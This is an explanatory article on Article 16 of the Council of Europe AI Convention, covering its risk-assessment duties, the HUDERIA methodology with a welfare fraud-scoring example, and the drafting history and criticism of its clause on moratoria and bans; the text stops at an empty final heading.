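# Article 16 of the Council of Europe AI Convention: managing risks and considering bans

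## The Convention and whom it binds

Article 16 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) requires each state that joins to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a state considers certain uses of AI incompatible with these values, it must also assess whether they need a moratorium (a temporary halt), a ban or some other measure, but the article does not oblige any state to ban anything. Article 16 is the whole of Chapter V. The Council of Europe (2024) adopted the Convention, number 225 in its treaty series, on 17 May 2024.

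The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, whose purpose is to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, but its members include all 27 EU countries as well as others such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. It cannot legislate for its members. Its Committee of Ministers adopts treaties, and each state then decides whether to join them. The best known of these treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950.

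A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states a wide margin in carrying them out. An ordinary convention would have imposed more concrete obligations and given rights to individuals and companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the advantages the preparatory committee saw in the looser form. It would avoid detailed rules that might be premature, make states more willing to commit themselves, and avoid rigid regulation that might obstruct innovation. Framework conventions are unusual for the Council of Europe, but this one is still a binding treaty, and all four paragraphs of Article 16 use the word "shall".

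Because the Convention's text is so general, readers rely heavily on the Explanatory Report, the official commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside it. The report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but that it may help readers understand the provisions. Stoyanova classifies it under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how to interpret treaties, as either part of the context of the wording or a supplementary aid. The report can therefore support one reading of a vague phrase over another, but it cannot add or remove duties.

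Few other sources are available. In 1965 the Committee of Ministers declined to publish the preparatory papers of Council of Europe treaties and agreed instead to publish reports that would not reveal what each delegation had argued. When Stoyanova asked for the papers on the AI Convention, the secretariat replied in April 2025 that they were not public.

### The negotiations, 2019 to 2024

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and that September it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do the study. CAHAI published the study in December 2020 and a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework a year later. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), was to negotiate the treaty. The CAI's mandate called for a binding instrument based on common principles, "conducive to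 innovation" and of a "transversal character", meaning that it cuts across sectors.

Representatives of the 46 member states made up the CAI, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* records that only they could vote, with one vote each. The European Commission took part on behalf of the EU. Eleven non-member states also took part: the Council of Europe's five observer states (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the United States and the Holy See) and Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

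Between April 2022 and March 2024, the CAI held ten plenary meetings and released four drafts. The largest change to the treaty's scope came in the July 2023 draft. Earlier versions covered AI activities by both public and private actors. They also defined the roles of "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject", and gave AI subjects specific rights such as human review. The July draft removed the three roles and the direct regulation of private actors, and later versions restored neither.

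It is hard to establish who pressed for this, because a smaller drafting group did much of the bargaining in confidence. Stoyanova cites complaints that American involvement weakened the safeguards and led to civil society being excluded from the drafting, but she finds the influence of individual states difficult to document. She is more confident, from comparing the published drafts, that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection.

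The Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians, made a similar complaint in an opinion of 16 April 2024. It welcomed the finished draft but objected that it did not cover public and private actors equally, and urged member states to close the gap when they ratified. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention a month later, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

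### Where Article 16 applies

Article 3 sets the scope of the whole treaty, including Article 16. The treaty covers activities within the lifecycle of AI systems, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. How strictly a Party (a state or the EU, once it has ratified) must apply the treaty to those activities depends mainly on who carries them out.

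The Convention applies in full to public authorities. The drafters understood "public authorities" to cover public bodies at every level, from municipalities to supranational institutions, as well as private persons exercising official authority. The same rule applies to private actors working on an authority's behalf, so the Convention covers a company that scores benefit claims under contract with a city in the same way as the city's welfare office.

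For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) lets each Party either apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to them or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks they create. Each Party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time. Norway declared on signing that it would apply Chapters II to VI. The EU made the same choice and will implement it through the AI Act, its own law on AI. Ukraine declared that it would take other appropriate measures. No other signatory had made a declaration by October 2026, so it is not yet known how the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan would treat their technology companies.

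How much the choice matters is disputed. Stoyanova finds the two options ultimately hard to tell apart. Under either, a Party must do something about private-sector risks and may, according to the Explanatory Report, use administrative or even voluntary measures instead of new legislation. For Article 16, though, the difference is fairly concrete. The article falls within Chapters II to VI and lists features that a state's risk measures must have, including documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Norway has committed itself to applying that list to private companies. Ukraine must address the risks from private companies in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, and can argue that this lets it omit items from the list. The drafters expected Parties that chose Ukraine's option to develop their approach over time, but set no deadline.

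Three kinds of activity fall partly or wholly outside the treaty:

- **National security.** A Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out. Such activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions. The exemption reaches only as far as the security purpose does. A system with both security and civilian uses stays within the treaty for the civilian ones, and so does ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake.
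- **National defence.** Defence matters are outside the Convention altogether. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. Other international law continues to apply.
- **Research and development.** The Convention does not cover work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system becomes available, it should in principle comply, and the drafters extended that to its design and development.

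The security exemption probably matters most for Article 16, because a government can describe some of the uses it might consider banning, such as mass surveillance, as protecting national security. A Party that does so has no duty under the Convention to assess whether such a use needs a ban, though its obligations under other human rights treaties remain.

### What a Party has to put in place

Like much of the treaty, Article 16 requires Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. A Party can pass new rules or rely on existing ones, and the drafters considered either course potentially sufficient. They also understood "measures" very broadly, to include legislation, administrative practice, non-binding guidance, industry agreements and case law. The rules need not mention AI, so a general law on data protection or discrimination can meet part of the obligation. A state could therefore ratify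 the Convention without passing an AI law, provided that its existing rules and institutions met the treaty's requirements.

Article 1(2) adds that measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how probable the harm is. A tool that helps to decide asylum claims calls for stronger measures than a tool that sorts a ministry's post. Each Party judges the level of risk for itself and balances the competing interests in each field. But under the Explanatory Report, it must first assess the risks and potential impacts in the given context, and only then decide whether its current rules are enough.

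States can use this flexibility only to strengthen protection. Under Articles 21 and 22, nothing in the Convention limits existing human rights or stops a Party from giving wider protection, so a state can adopt stricter risk rules or more bans. A state cannot opt out of Article 16 when it joins. The only reservation the treaty permits is for federal states, and it concerns the division of powers between central and regional governments. The central government must still apply the Convention, and for matters within the regions' powers, it must inform the regions of the provisions and encourage them to act.

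### Supervision

Supervision of the Convention relies on reports, discussion among the Parties and national bodies that each Party sets up. No court hears complaints under the Convention, and no international body can penalise a Party for neglecting Article 16.

Each Party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address private-sector risks. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, which will decide their format. The treaty sets no fixed interval between the Conference's meetings. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

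The Conference can recommend how to interpret or apply the Convention, including what particular legal terms mean. That could matter for Article 16, which depends heavily on words the treaty does not define, such as "incompatible" and "appropriate". The recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. If two Parties disagree over the treaty, they must seek to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and they can use the Conference as a forum.

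Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one domestic mechanism to oversee compliance, which must be independent and impartial and have sufficient powers, expertise and resources. A Party can give the task to an existing institution, such as a data protection authority or an equality body. The drafters accepted that the overseer might sit inside a government department, as long as it is functionally independent, with sufficient distance from the officials whose conduct it examines. This national body is likely to matter more to a Party's residents than any body in Strasbourg, because only it has a standing duty to check whether the state has carried out Article 16.

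The AI Convention could also have an indirect effect through the European Court of Human Rights. The Court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova expects the AI Convention's principles, including risk management, to serve as interpretative guidance in this way. The Court's judgments bind the Council's member states, but not the United States, Canada or Japan.

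### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention is not in force, so Article 16 does not yet bind anyone. After signing the Convention, a signatory must also ratify, accept or approve it. Article 30 requires five signatories to do so, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. For example, if this requirement were met on 15 December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

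On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the Convention (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

| Signatories | Number | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | 15 | 0 |
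| Other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | 0 |
| European Union | 1 | 1 |

The European Parliament consented to the EU's ratification on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). This counts as one of the five ratifications needed for the Convention to enter into force. Four more are needed, and at least three of them must come from member states of the Council of Europe, which the EU is not. No EU country has signed in its own name. Six of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped draft the text have not signed either: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

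Some websites nevertheless describe the treaty as in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the starting date and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The treaty database shows only signatures for the United Kingdom and Norway, and no entry for France.

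Two of the likelier candidates to ratify are moving slowly. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in June 2026, nearly two years after Britain signed, a member of the House of Lords asked the government when it intended to ratify. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but it is still drafting the necessary legislation, which will include rules on risk assessment and supervision. Public consultation on the draft will not begin until spring 2027, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from OFCOM, the Swiss communications regulator. Countries that took no part in the negotiations must also wait, because the Committee of Ministers can invite them to join only once the Convention is in force.

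## The duty to assess and reduce risks

The first three paragraphs of Article 16 describe a cycle. Paragraph 1 requires each Party to have measures for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, and paragraph 2 lists seven features those measures must have. Paragraph 3 requires measures that seek to ensure an adequate response to harmful impacts, and lessons from those impacts should feed back into the Party's risk management.

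The Convention defines neither "risk" nor "impact", but Article 16 gives them different meanings. An impact is an effect on human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A family's loss of housing benefit because of a faulty score is an actual impact if it has happened, and a potential impact if it could happen but has not. A risk is the prospect of a harmful impact, and it grows with the severity and probability of that impact. Because paragraph 1 concerns risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a developer that assesses only the dangers to its own profits or reputation has not made the assessment the article describes.

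Parties must also take into account the principles in Chapter III of the Convention: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Measuring how often a system makes mistakes is therefore not enough, because an accurate system can still leave people unable to find out why an office rejected their request.

### Who has to act

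The duty falls on the state, which decides who carries out the assessments. According to the Explanatory Report, assessment can happen at the regulatory level, where the state sorts AI systems into risk classes, and at the operational level, where the organisations responsible for a particular system assess it.

Suppose a city uses an AI system to score welfare claimants for the risk of fraud, and its investigators look into the people with the highest scores. The national parliament could classify all such systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. The state could also leave the city and its supplier to assess this one system, or combine the two approaches. It may require operational assessments only for predefined categories of system. It may also ask less of private firms with little capacity, particularly in documentation and in communication with authorities and stakeholders.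 Whatever it chooses, the state is accountable to the other Parties for whether its measures apply to the city. Article 20 also requires the state to encourage expert skills among the people who assess and reduce risks.

### The seven features of paragraph 2

| Item | What the measures must do | "Where appropriate"? | What the city might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Take account of context and intended use | No | Treat a score that stops payments as riskier than one that prompts a phone call |
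| (b) | Take account of the severity and probability of impacts | No | Estimate how many honest claimants the system will flag and what they could lose |
| (c) | Consider the views of stakeholders, especially people whose rights are at stake | Yes | Consult claimants and advice centres |
| (d) | Apply repeatedly over the lifecycle | No | Repeat the assessment when benefit rules change |
| (e) | Include monitoring for risks and harm | No | Track false accusations, broken down by group |
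| (f) | Include documentation of risks, impacts and the approach to managing them | No | Record the assessment and the reasons for accepting any remaining risk |
| (g) | Require testing before first use and after significant changes | Yes | Try the system on closed cases, and again after the supplier retrains it |

Only items (c) and (g) contain the words "where appropriate". The opening of paragraph 2 includes "as appropriate", but the most natural reading is that this concerns how far measures should vary between systems. It does not let a Party drop items from the list. The Explanatory Report also applies "as appropriate" to repetition over the lifecycle, but item (d) has no such qualification, and the treaty's wording should prevail over the report's.

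On items (a) and (b), the drafters added that duration and reversibility matter as well as severity and probability. Assessments may also cover environmental concerns and the expected benefits to society. The city could therefore weigh the money it expects to recover against the harm to people it wrongly accuses, but neither the article nor the commentary specifies how much benefit would justify a given harm.

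Item (c) is the weakest of the seven. A Party's measures must "consider" people's perspectives, which a city could arguably do by reading research about claimants without meeting any. The Explanatory Report loosens the requirement further by limiting it to what is practicable, though it also includes outside technical experts and civil society among those whose perspectives count.

The documentation requirement is firmer. The drafters expected both technical records and records of risks and harm, with regular updates. But item (f) does not give claimants a right to read these records, and the Explanatory Report mentions public reporting only as a possibility. Claimants have to rely on Article 14, on remedies. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must have measures to document relevant information about it and, where appropriate and applicable, make that information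 available to the people affected. They must receive enough to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed.

The Explanatory Report suggests that Parties may give independent auditors access to aspects of a system for testing. It does not require outside testing, so the city's supplier could run the tests itself.

Paragraph 3 uses softer verbs than paragraph 2. Measures must "seek to ensure" that harmful impacts are adequately addressed, and Parties "should" document those impacts and their response. Item (f) of paragraph 2 already requires documentation of actual impacts, so the softer wording makes less difference than it appears to. If the city discovers that it has wrongly stopped payments, it has to record this and should use what it has learned when it next assesses the system.

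### How the common method became optional

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early proposal by the CAI's chair dated 30 June 2022, would have required all Parties to base their methods for assessing risks and impacts on the same model, set out in an appendix to the treaty. Each method had to contain "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying systems that posed significant risks. For those systems, its Article 12 required states to oblige providers and users to take all necessary preventive and mitigating measures and to keep records. National supervisory authorities would check compliance.

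The appendix contained only the words "Under development". The draft would have committed states to a model they had not yet seen, and once the model existed, the Parties could have revised it only by unanimous agreement.

Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the appendix. Article 24 required the state to give providers and users "effective guidance" on how to assess and reduce risks. Article 25 still required the state to ensure that providers and users took sufficient preventive and mitigating measures and kept records. The adopted text has no provider or user roles. It requires the state to have measures for prevention and mitigation and lets the state decide which organisations must do what.

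The final version is stronger than these drafts in some respects. Its paragraph 2 includes testing before first use and continuous monitoring, which neither draft listed in its chapter on risk. But the final version is weaker on the views of affected people. The January 2023 draft required assessments to integrate those views, without the words "where appropriate" that the final version adds.

The Explanatory Report keeps part of the original plan. It refers to developing a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria", almost the same phrase that the June 2022 draft had in a binding article.

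Business groups wanted flexibility of their own. The International Chamber of Commerce's *ICC comments on the Council of Europe draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that September, supported risk assessment in principle but opposed requiring a full framework for every AI system. The Chamber made three main requests on this subject:

- Impact management frameworks should apply only to "genuinely high-risk" systems, with a lighter approach for the rest.
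- The article on risk management should include the words "in accordance with national laws and regulations", because some countries rely on voluntary frameworks and others on legal requirements.
- Responsibilities should match each organisation's role, size and capacity. Developers would concentrate on risks from design and testing, and the organisations using a system on risks specific to its context. Small firms, which often rely on models that others have trained, could not assess everything.

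The negotiators did not restrict Article 16 to high-risk systems or add the phrase about national law, but the Explanatory Report allows states to limit operational assessments to chosen categories and to take account of what private firms can manage. A government can therefore grant most of the Chamber's first and third requests.

### HUDERIA, step by step

The CAI later produced a common method outside the treaty, the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), or HUDERIA. It adopted HUDERIA on 28 November 2024, six months after the Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had prepared the original proposal at the request of a working group of CAHAI, the CAI's predecessor. HUDERIA is not binding, and the CAI did not intend it as an aid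 to interpreting the Convention. Parties can use all or part of it, or a different method, as long as they meet the requirements of Chapter V.

HUDERIA has four stages and a process of repeated review. Users may change the order or leave stages out. If the city with the fraud-scoring system followed all of them, it would begin with the **context-based risk analysis (COBRA)**. Its staff would describe the system's purpose, its data and the people it could affect. They would then look for risk factors in the setting where the city will use the system, in its design and development, and in how staff will operate it.

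The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (April 2026 edition) provides lists of questions and examples for this stage, several of which concern welfare. According to one entry, when authorities use AI to detect wrongly paid benefits, mistakes can have severe consequences and often affect people in vulnerable situations. For decisions about public benefits, the lists give seven areas of concern, including privacy, equality, property and the rights of children.

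COBRA ends with a triage. If significant harm is unlikely, the city can stop the assessment there. If the city judges the system incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it should not go ahead with the system. The city also considers what HUDERIA calls "zero questions", which are about whether the system is worth building or using at all. One is whether an existing process would do the job better. Random checks, or a comparison with tax records, might uncover as much fraud with less harm. The city also asks whether the data are good enough and whether it has the staff and money to control the risks.

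The next step, **stakeholder engagement**, is optional. The city works out who could be affected, sets objectives, chooses a consultation method and carries it out. Its staff also reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. Officials with steady salaries may not realise that a claimant on irregular shifts has to report a new income every week, and that the system could mistake this for suspicious behaviour.

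In the **risk and impact assessment**, the city examines how each harm could come about and rates its probability and severity. It rates severity on three factors: scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects and for how long) and reversibility (how far the city could restore people to their earlier position).

Suppose that 20,000 people claim benefits and 400 of them are committing fraud. The system flags 320 of the 400, but it also flags 5% of the 19,600 honest claimants, which is 980 people. It has classified almost 95% of all claimants correctly, yet about three out of four people it flags are honest. The COBRA lists include a warning against judging a system by accuracy alone, for this kind of reason.

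If a flag stops someone's payments, the scale of the harm is high because the money pays for food and rent. The scope is at least 980 people, and the city would need to check whether some groups are much more exposed than others. The harm may be only partly reversible, since the city can repay the money but may not be able to undo an eviction. The probability of a false flag is one in 20 for honest claimants overall and could be far higher for those with irregular incomes.

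HUDERIA does not prescribe a formula for combining the four ratings, so the city could use a numerical matrix or a written judgement. The guidance suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and lesser harm to many.

The last step is the **mitigation plan**, which ranks four responses by preference: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The city could avoid the worst harm by never letting a score stop payments automatically. It could mitigate the rest by having a caseworker review each flag before an investigation starts. If it still withheld money wrongly, it would repay the money and clear the claimant's record. If that was not enough, it could compensate the claimant for losses such as debt charges. The plan also assigns responsibilities and, where appropriate, explains how people can seek a remedy. The city would review all this when the system, the benefit rules or the claimant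 population changed.

### From guidance to practice

The lists in the April 2026 edition are the first part of a larger set of practical materials, the HUDERIA Model. The CAI adopted them at its last plenary, in November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *14th Plenary Meeting* (2025). The April 2026 edition states that the Committee of Ministers "approved" the Model on 25 February 2026, but the decision of that date, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of it.

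Sources also differ on HUDERIA's purpose. The Council of Europe's news item *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026) describes the methodology as supporting the implementation of the Convention, but the preface to the Model states that HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing" the Convention. The preface is more reliable because it sets out the terms on which the CAI adopted the Model. States therefore do not have to use HUDERIA to comply with Article 16, and using it does not prove that they comply.

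Practical experience is limited so far. About 90 people, including staff of justice ministries, data protection authorities and security services, attended a training course in Strasbourg in June 2025. In September, participants in a pilot workshop in Bucharest worked through a cybercrime case. Ukraine has tried HUDERIA with start-ups in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop products in contact with the authorities. The plenary report mentions positive feedback on the Strasbourg course but contains no evidence that an assessment led anyone to change or abandon a system.

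The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025, and a new Steering Committee on New and Emerging Technologies (CDNET) has taken over the work. An online tool is planned. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists working group sessions in June 2026 on two further parts of the Model, one of them procurement guidelines. The guidelines could help a city that buys its fraud-scoring system from a supplier and has little say in the design.

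### Is the duty too flexible?

One criticism of Article 16 is that it leaves states so much freedom that nobody can compare their performance or tell when one is in breach. One state could treat the city's system as a serious risk and another as routine administration, and both could defend their choice under paragraph 2.

According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters wanted a "uniform approach" to assessing risks, but assumed that Parties are "best placed to make relevant regulatory choices" given their own legal, political, economic and social conditions.

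This is a good argument for letting states choose their own institutions. A country whose regions run the welfare system needs different arrangements from one with a national benefits agency, and a treaty open to both Japan and Ukraine could hardly prescribe a single type of regulator. The argument is weaker for letting states choose how to measure harm. Losing a month's rent harms an honest claimant in Oslo about as much as one in Montevideo. The treaty could have included shared definitions and a minimum set of information to record without interfering much in any state's legal system.

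The criticism seems right about comparison. Even if every Party adopted HUDERIA, their results would not be comparable, because each user can combine the ratings differently. The appendix planned in 2022 might have solved this, but it was blank, so there is no way to know.

The criticism is less persuasive on enforcement. Items (d), (e) and (f) are unconditional, and compliance with them leaves evidence. A national oversight body can ask the city when it last assessed the system, what its monitoring has found and where the records are. If the city has no such evidence and no national measure required any, the state will struggle to argue that it has complied. It would be much harder to prove that an assessment was too lenient, or that testing was "appropriate" when the state had decided it was not.

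The Conference of the Parties decides the format of national reports, so it could make comparison easier without amending the treaty. It could ask every Party to report which kinds of system it has assessed, what criteria it used, and what harm it found. But the Conference must first adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so governments that prefer vague reports could resist a more demanding process.

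## The duty to consider a moratorium or a ban

Paragraph 4 of Article 16 concerns uses of AI that ordinary risk management may not make acceptable. It requires each Party only to assess whether a moratorium, a ban or another measure is needed for such uses. The Party decides for itself whether a use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law and, if so, whether to adopt any of these measures.

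### The wording of paragraph 4

The adopted text provides that each Party "shall assess the need" for a moratorium, ban or other appropriate measures. A Party that considers a use incompatible and never examines these options is in breach of the treaty. But paragraph 4 sets no deadline and does not specify who must make the assessment. It also does not require the Party to publish or even record the result, because the documentation requirement in paragraph 2 applies to the general risk measures in paragraph 1.

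The Party must consider "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". The last option is very broad and might include requiring a judge's approval for each use or letting only specially trained staff operate a system. Read alone, paragraph 4 might even let a Party conclude that it needs no measure at all. That conclusion is hard to defend once a Party has found a use incompatible with human rights, because Article 4 requires Parties to have measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their human rights obligations. A Party has more discretion when a use threatens democracy, because Article 5 requires only measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions.

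The phrase "certain uses" means that states assess what people do with a system, not the technology itself. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or identify a protester in a crowd, and a state can ban the second use without affecting the first.

The phrase "where it considers" gives each Party control over whether the duty arises at all, and the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report confirms that each Party determines what is "incompatible". Oddly, a government therefore has to condemn a use before it must consider stopping it, and has no such duty if it never condemns any. Ignoring the evidence is harder, because paragraphs 1 to 3 require measures for identifying risks and monitoring harm, and international law requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. If a Party's own monitoring showed that a system regularly led to unlawful arrests, the Party would struggle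 to maintain in good faith that the question of incompatibility had never arisen.

The treaty does not define "incompatible". The duty covers any use that is incompatible with human rights, the functioning of democracy "or" the rule of law, so one of the three is enough. The drafts of July and December 2023 had "and", which a government could have read as limiting the duty to uses incompatible with all three. Under the final wording, a network of automated accounts that distorts an election could qualify even if nobody can name an individual whose rights it violated.

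### Guidance on choosing a measure

Under paragraphs 111 and 112 of the Explanatory Report, a Party should consider a moratorium or ban only if it judges that a use poses an "unacceptable risk", because these measures are so grave. The drafters did not define this term either, but it suggests a distinction between uses that a state can fix and uses that it cannot. Suppose that an immigration office rejects asylum claims because of an AI score and gives no reasons. A government could find this incompatible with human rights but decide that written reasons and a full review by an official would solve the problem. A ban would be for cases in which the risk remained unacceptable even with such safeguards.

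The commentary suggests that Parties may also examine whether they could mitigate the risk in another way. Because this is a suggestion, a state that bans a use without first trying milder measures does not contradict the commentary, although its own constitution may require more.

Moratoria and bans should come with review procedures. A Party might lift a ban once the risk has fallen far enough or someone has found a way to control it. Review can also lead to stricter rules if new unacceptable practices appear. Since even a ban should be open to review, its main difference from a moratorium is that it continues if nobody acts, whereas a moratorium with an end date lapses.

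The drafters also noted the importance of public consultation. Article 19 requires Parties to seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion "as appropriate", and the commentary's examples include citizen juries, public hearings and surveys. A government that banned a use, or decided against a ban, without consulting anyone would be ignoring the drafters' advice but would not clearly breach the treaty.

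### From a list of bans to a duty to assess

The CAI's work began with a much stricter text.

| Draft | What states had to do | When | List of banned practices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Make moratoria and bans possible in domestic law, and ban the listed practices | For measures beyond the list: an unacceptable risk, with no other way to mitigate it | Yes |
| January 2023 | Make moratoria and bans possible in domestic law | The competent national authority considers one appropriate and necessary | No |
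| July and December 2023 | Put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or other measures | Uses "are considered" incompatible, without saying by whom | No |
| March 2024 and final text | Assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures | The Party considers a use incompatible | No |

The Council of Europe's June 2022 draft dealt with bans in two articles. One of them, Article 13, required states to make full or partial moratoria and bans possible, but only where there was an "objective basis" for finding the risk unacceptable and no other means of mitigating it. States also had to set up independent procedures for reversing a moratorium or ban. The final commentary is looser. It makes the search for milder measures optional and calls for review that is "appropriately organised" rather than independent.

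Article 14 of the same draft prohibited three groups of practices outright:

- Public authorities could not use AI with biometrics (data about the body, such as facial features or fingerprints) to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions.
- Nobody could use AI for social scoring to determine access to essential services, if it led to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that was unjustified or out of proportion to people's behaviour.
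- Public authorities could not use AI for any other purpose that was incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, had no legitimate aim and was not necessary in a democratic society.

The first two groups resemble examples in the final report of CAHAI, the CAI's predecessor. *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), by Global Partners Digital, a digital rights organisation that observed the negotiations, quotes the passage. CAHAI had suggested that biometric systems could pose an unacceptable risk "in particular if they lead to mass surveillance". The June draft dropped this qualification and made no exceptions. Taken literally, it would have stopped police from using AI to match a fingerprint from a murder scene.

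The Council of Europe's draft of January 2023 no longer contained the list and required states only to provide for the "possibility" of a moratorium or ban on certain applications. Global Partners Digital pointed out that the draft contained no red lines (uses that the treaty itself would forbid) and let states classify and prohibit systems in different ways.

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, strengthened the clause again. It would have required states to take legislative or other measures to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures. The same words appear in Article 16(3) of the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December. But an asterisk in the July draft marks the article as a proposal by the chair that the committee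 had not yet discussed. In the December draft, the whole article is in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not agreed on a text. The published drafts therefore do not show that governments abandoned a commitment they had accepted.

Within the next three months, the duty to "assess the need" replaced the duty to have mechanisms. The new wording appears in the text that the CAI submitted to the Committee of Ministers on 15 March 2024, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024).

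The change is smaller than it looks, because neither version obliges a state to ban any use of AI. Under the December wording, a state could have complied by giving a minister the power to ban uses of AI, even if the minister never used it. The final text requires no such power, but it does require a Party to examine every use that it considers incompatible. The main drawback of the change is that compliance is harder to check, since outsiders can find out whether a legal power exists much more easily than whether a government has examined a use.

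The drafting group met in confidence, so it is unclear which delegation asked for the change. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, finds that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations, but this does not establish that either wanted a weaker paragraph 4. There is more evidence about who was absent. According to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, which relies on reporting by Euractiv, the United States proposed excluding non-governmental organisations from the drafting. AlgorithmWatch, one of the organisations affected, had joined a campaign of around 177 groups for an outright ban on biometric recognition.

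### What the critics asked for

Civil society groups had asked for more than a duty to assess. In a joint letter of July 2023, published in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), they called for "clear guidelines and criteria" for prohibiting unacceptable systems.

Similar objections followed as the negotiations ended. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Parliamentary Assembly, collected them in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report for the Assembly's legal affairs committee. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, objected that the draft had no red lines, no clear criteria for bans and no examples. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions also objected to the lack of clear criteria. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights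 wanted criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks in all the states that joined. Amnesty International went further and wanted the treaty to ban particular practices, such as public facial recognition and predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crimes or offenders.

A list would have been easy to apply, but it would have covered only the practices its drafters thought of. Criteria could also have covered new practices, though governments may find them harder to accept for that reason.

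Ævarsdóttir objected that paragraph 4 left states "too much leeway". She proposed returning almost to the December wording, with mechanisms for "a moratorium or ban or limitations" where uses "are considered incompatible". She thought this would require states to prohibit, suspend or limit any practice that domestic authorities or the Conference of the Parties considered incompatible. Her wording does not clearly require this, since a state can have a mechanism and not use it. But it would have removed "where it considers", the phrase that gives a Party its strongest argument that only its own opinion counts.

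The Assembly approved the draft treaty unanimously on 18 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The Committee of Ministers nevertheless left paragraph 4 unchanged in substance. Two of Ævarsdóttir's other ideas do not depend on the wording and remain possible. The Conference of the Parties could give examples of uses that states should prohibit, and national oversight bodies could propose their own lists.

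### Does paragraph 4 change anything?

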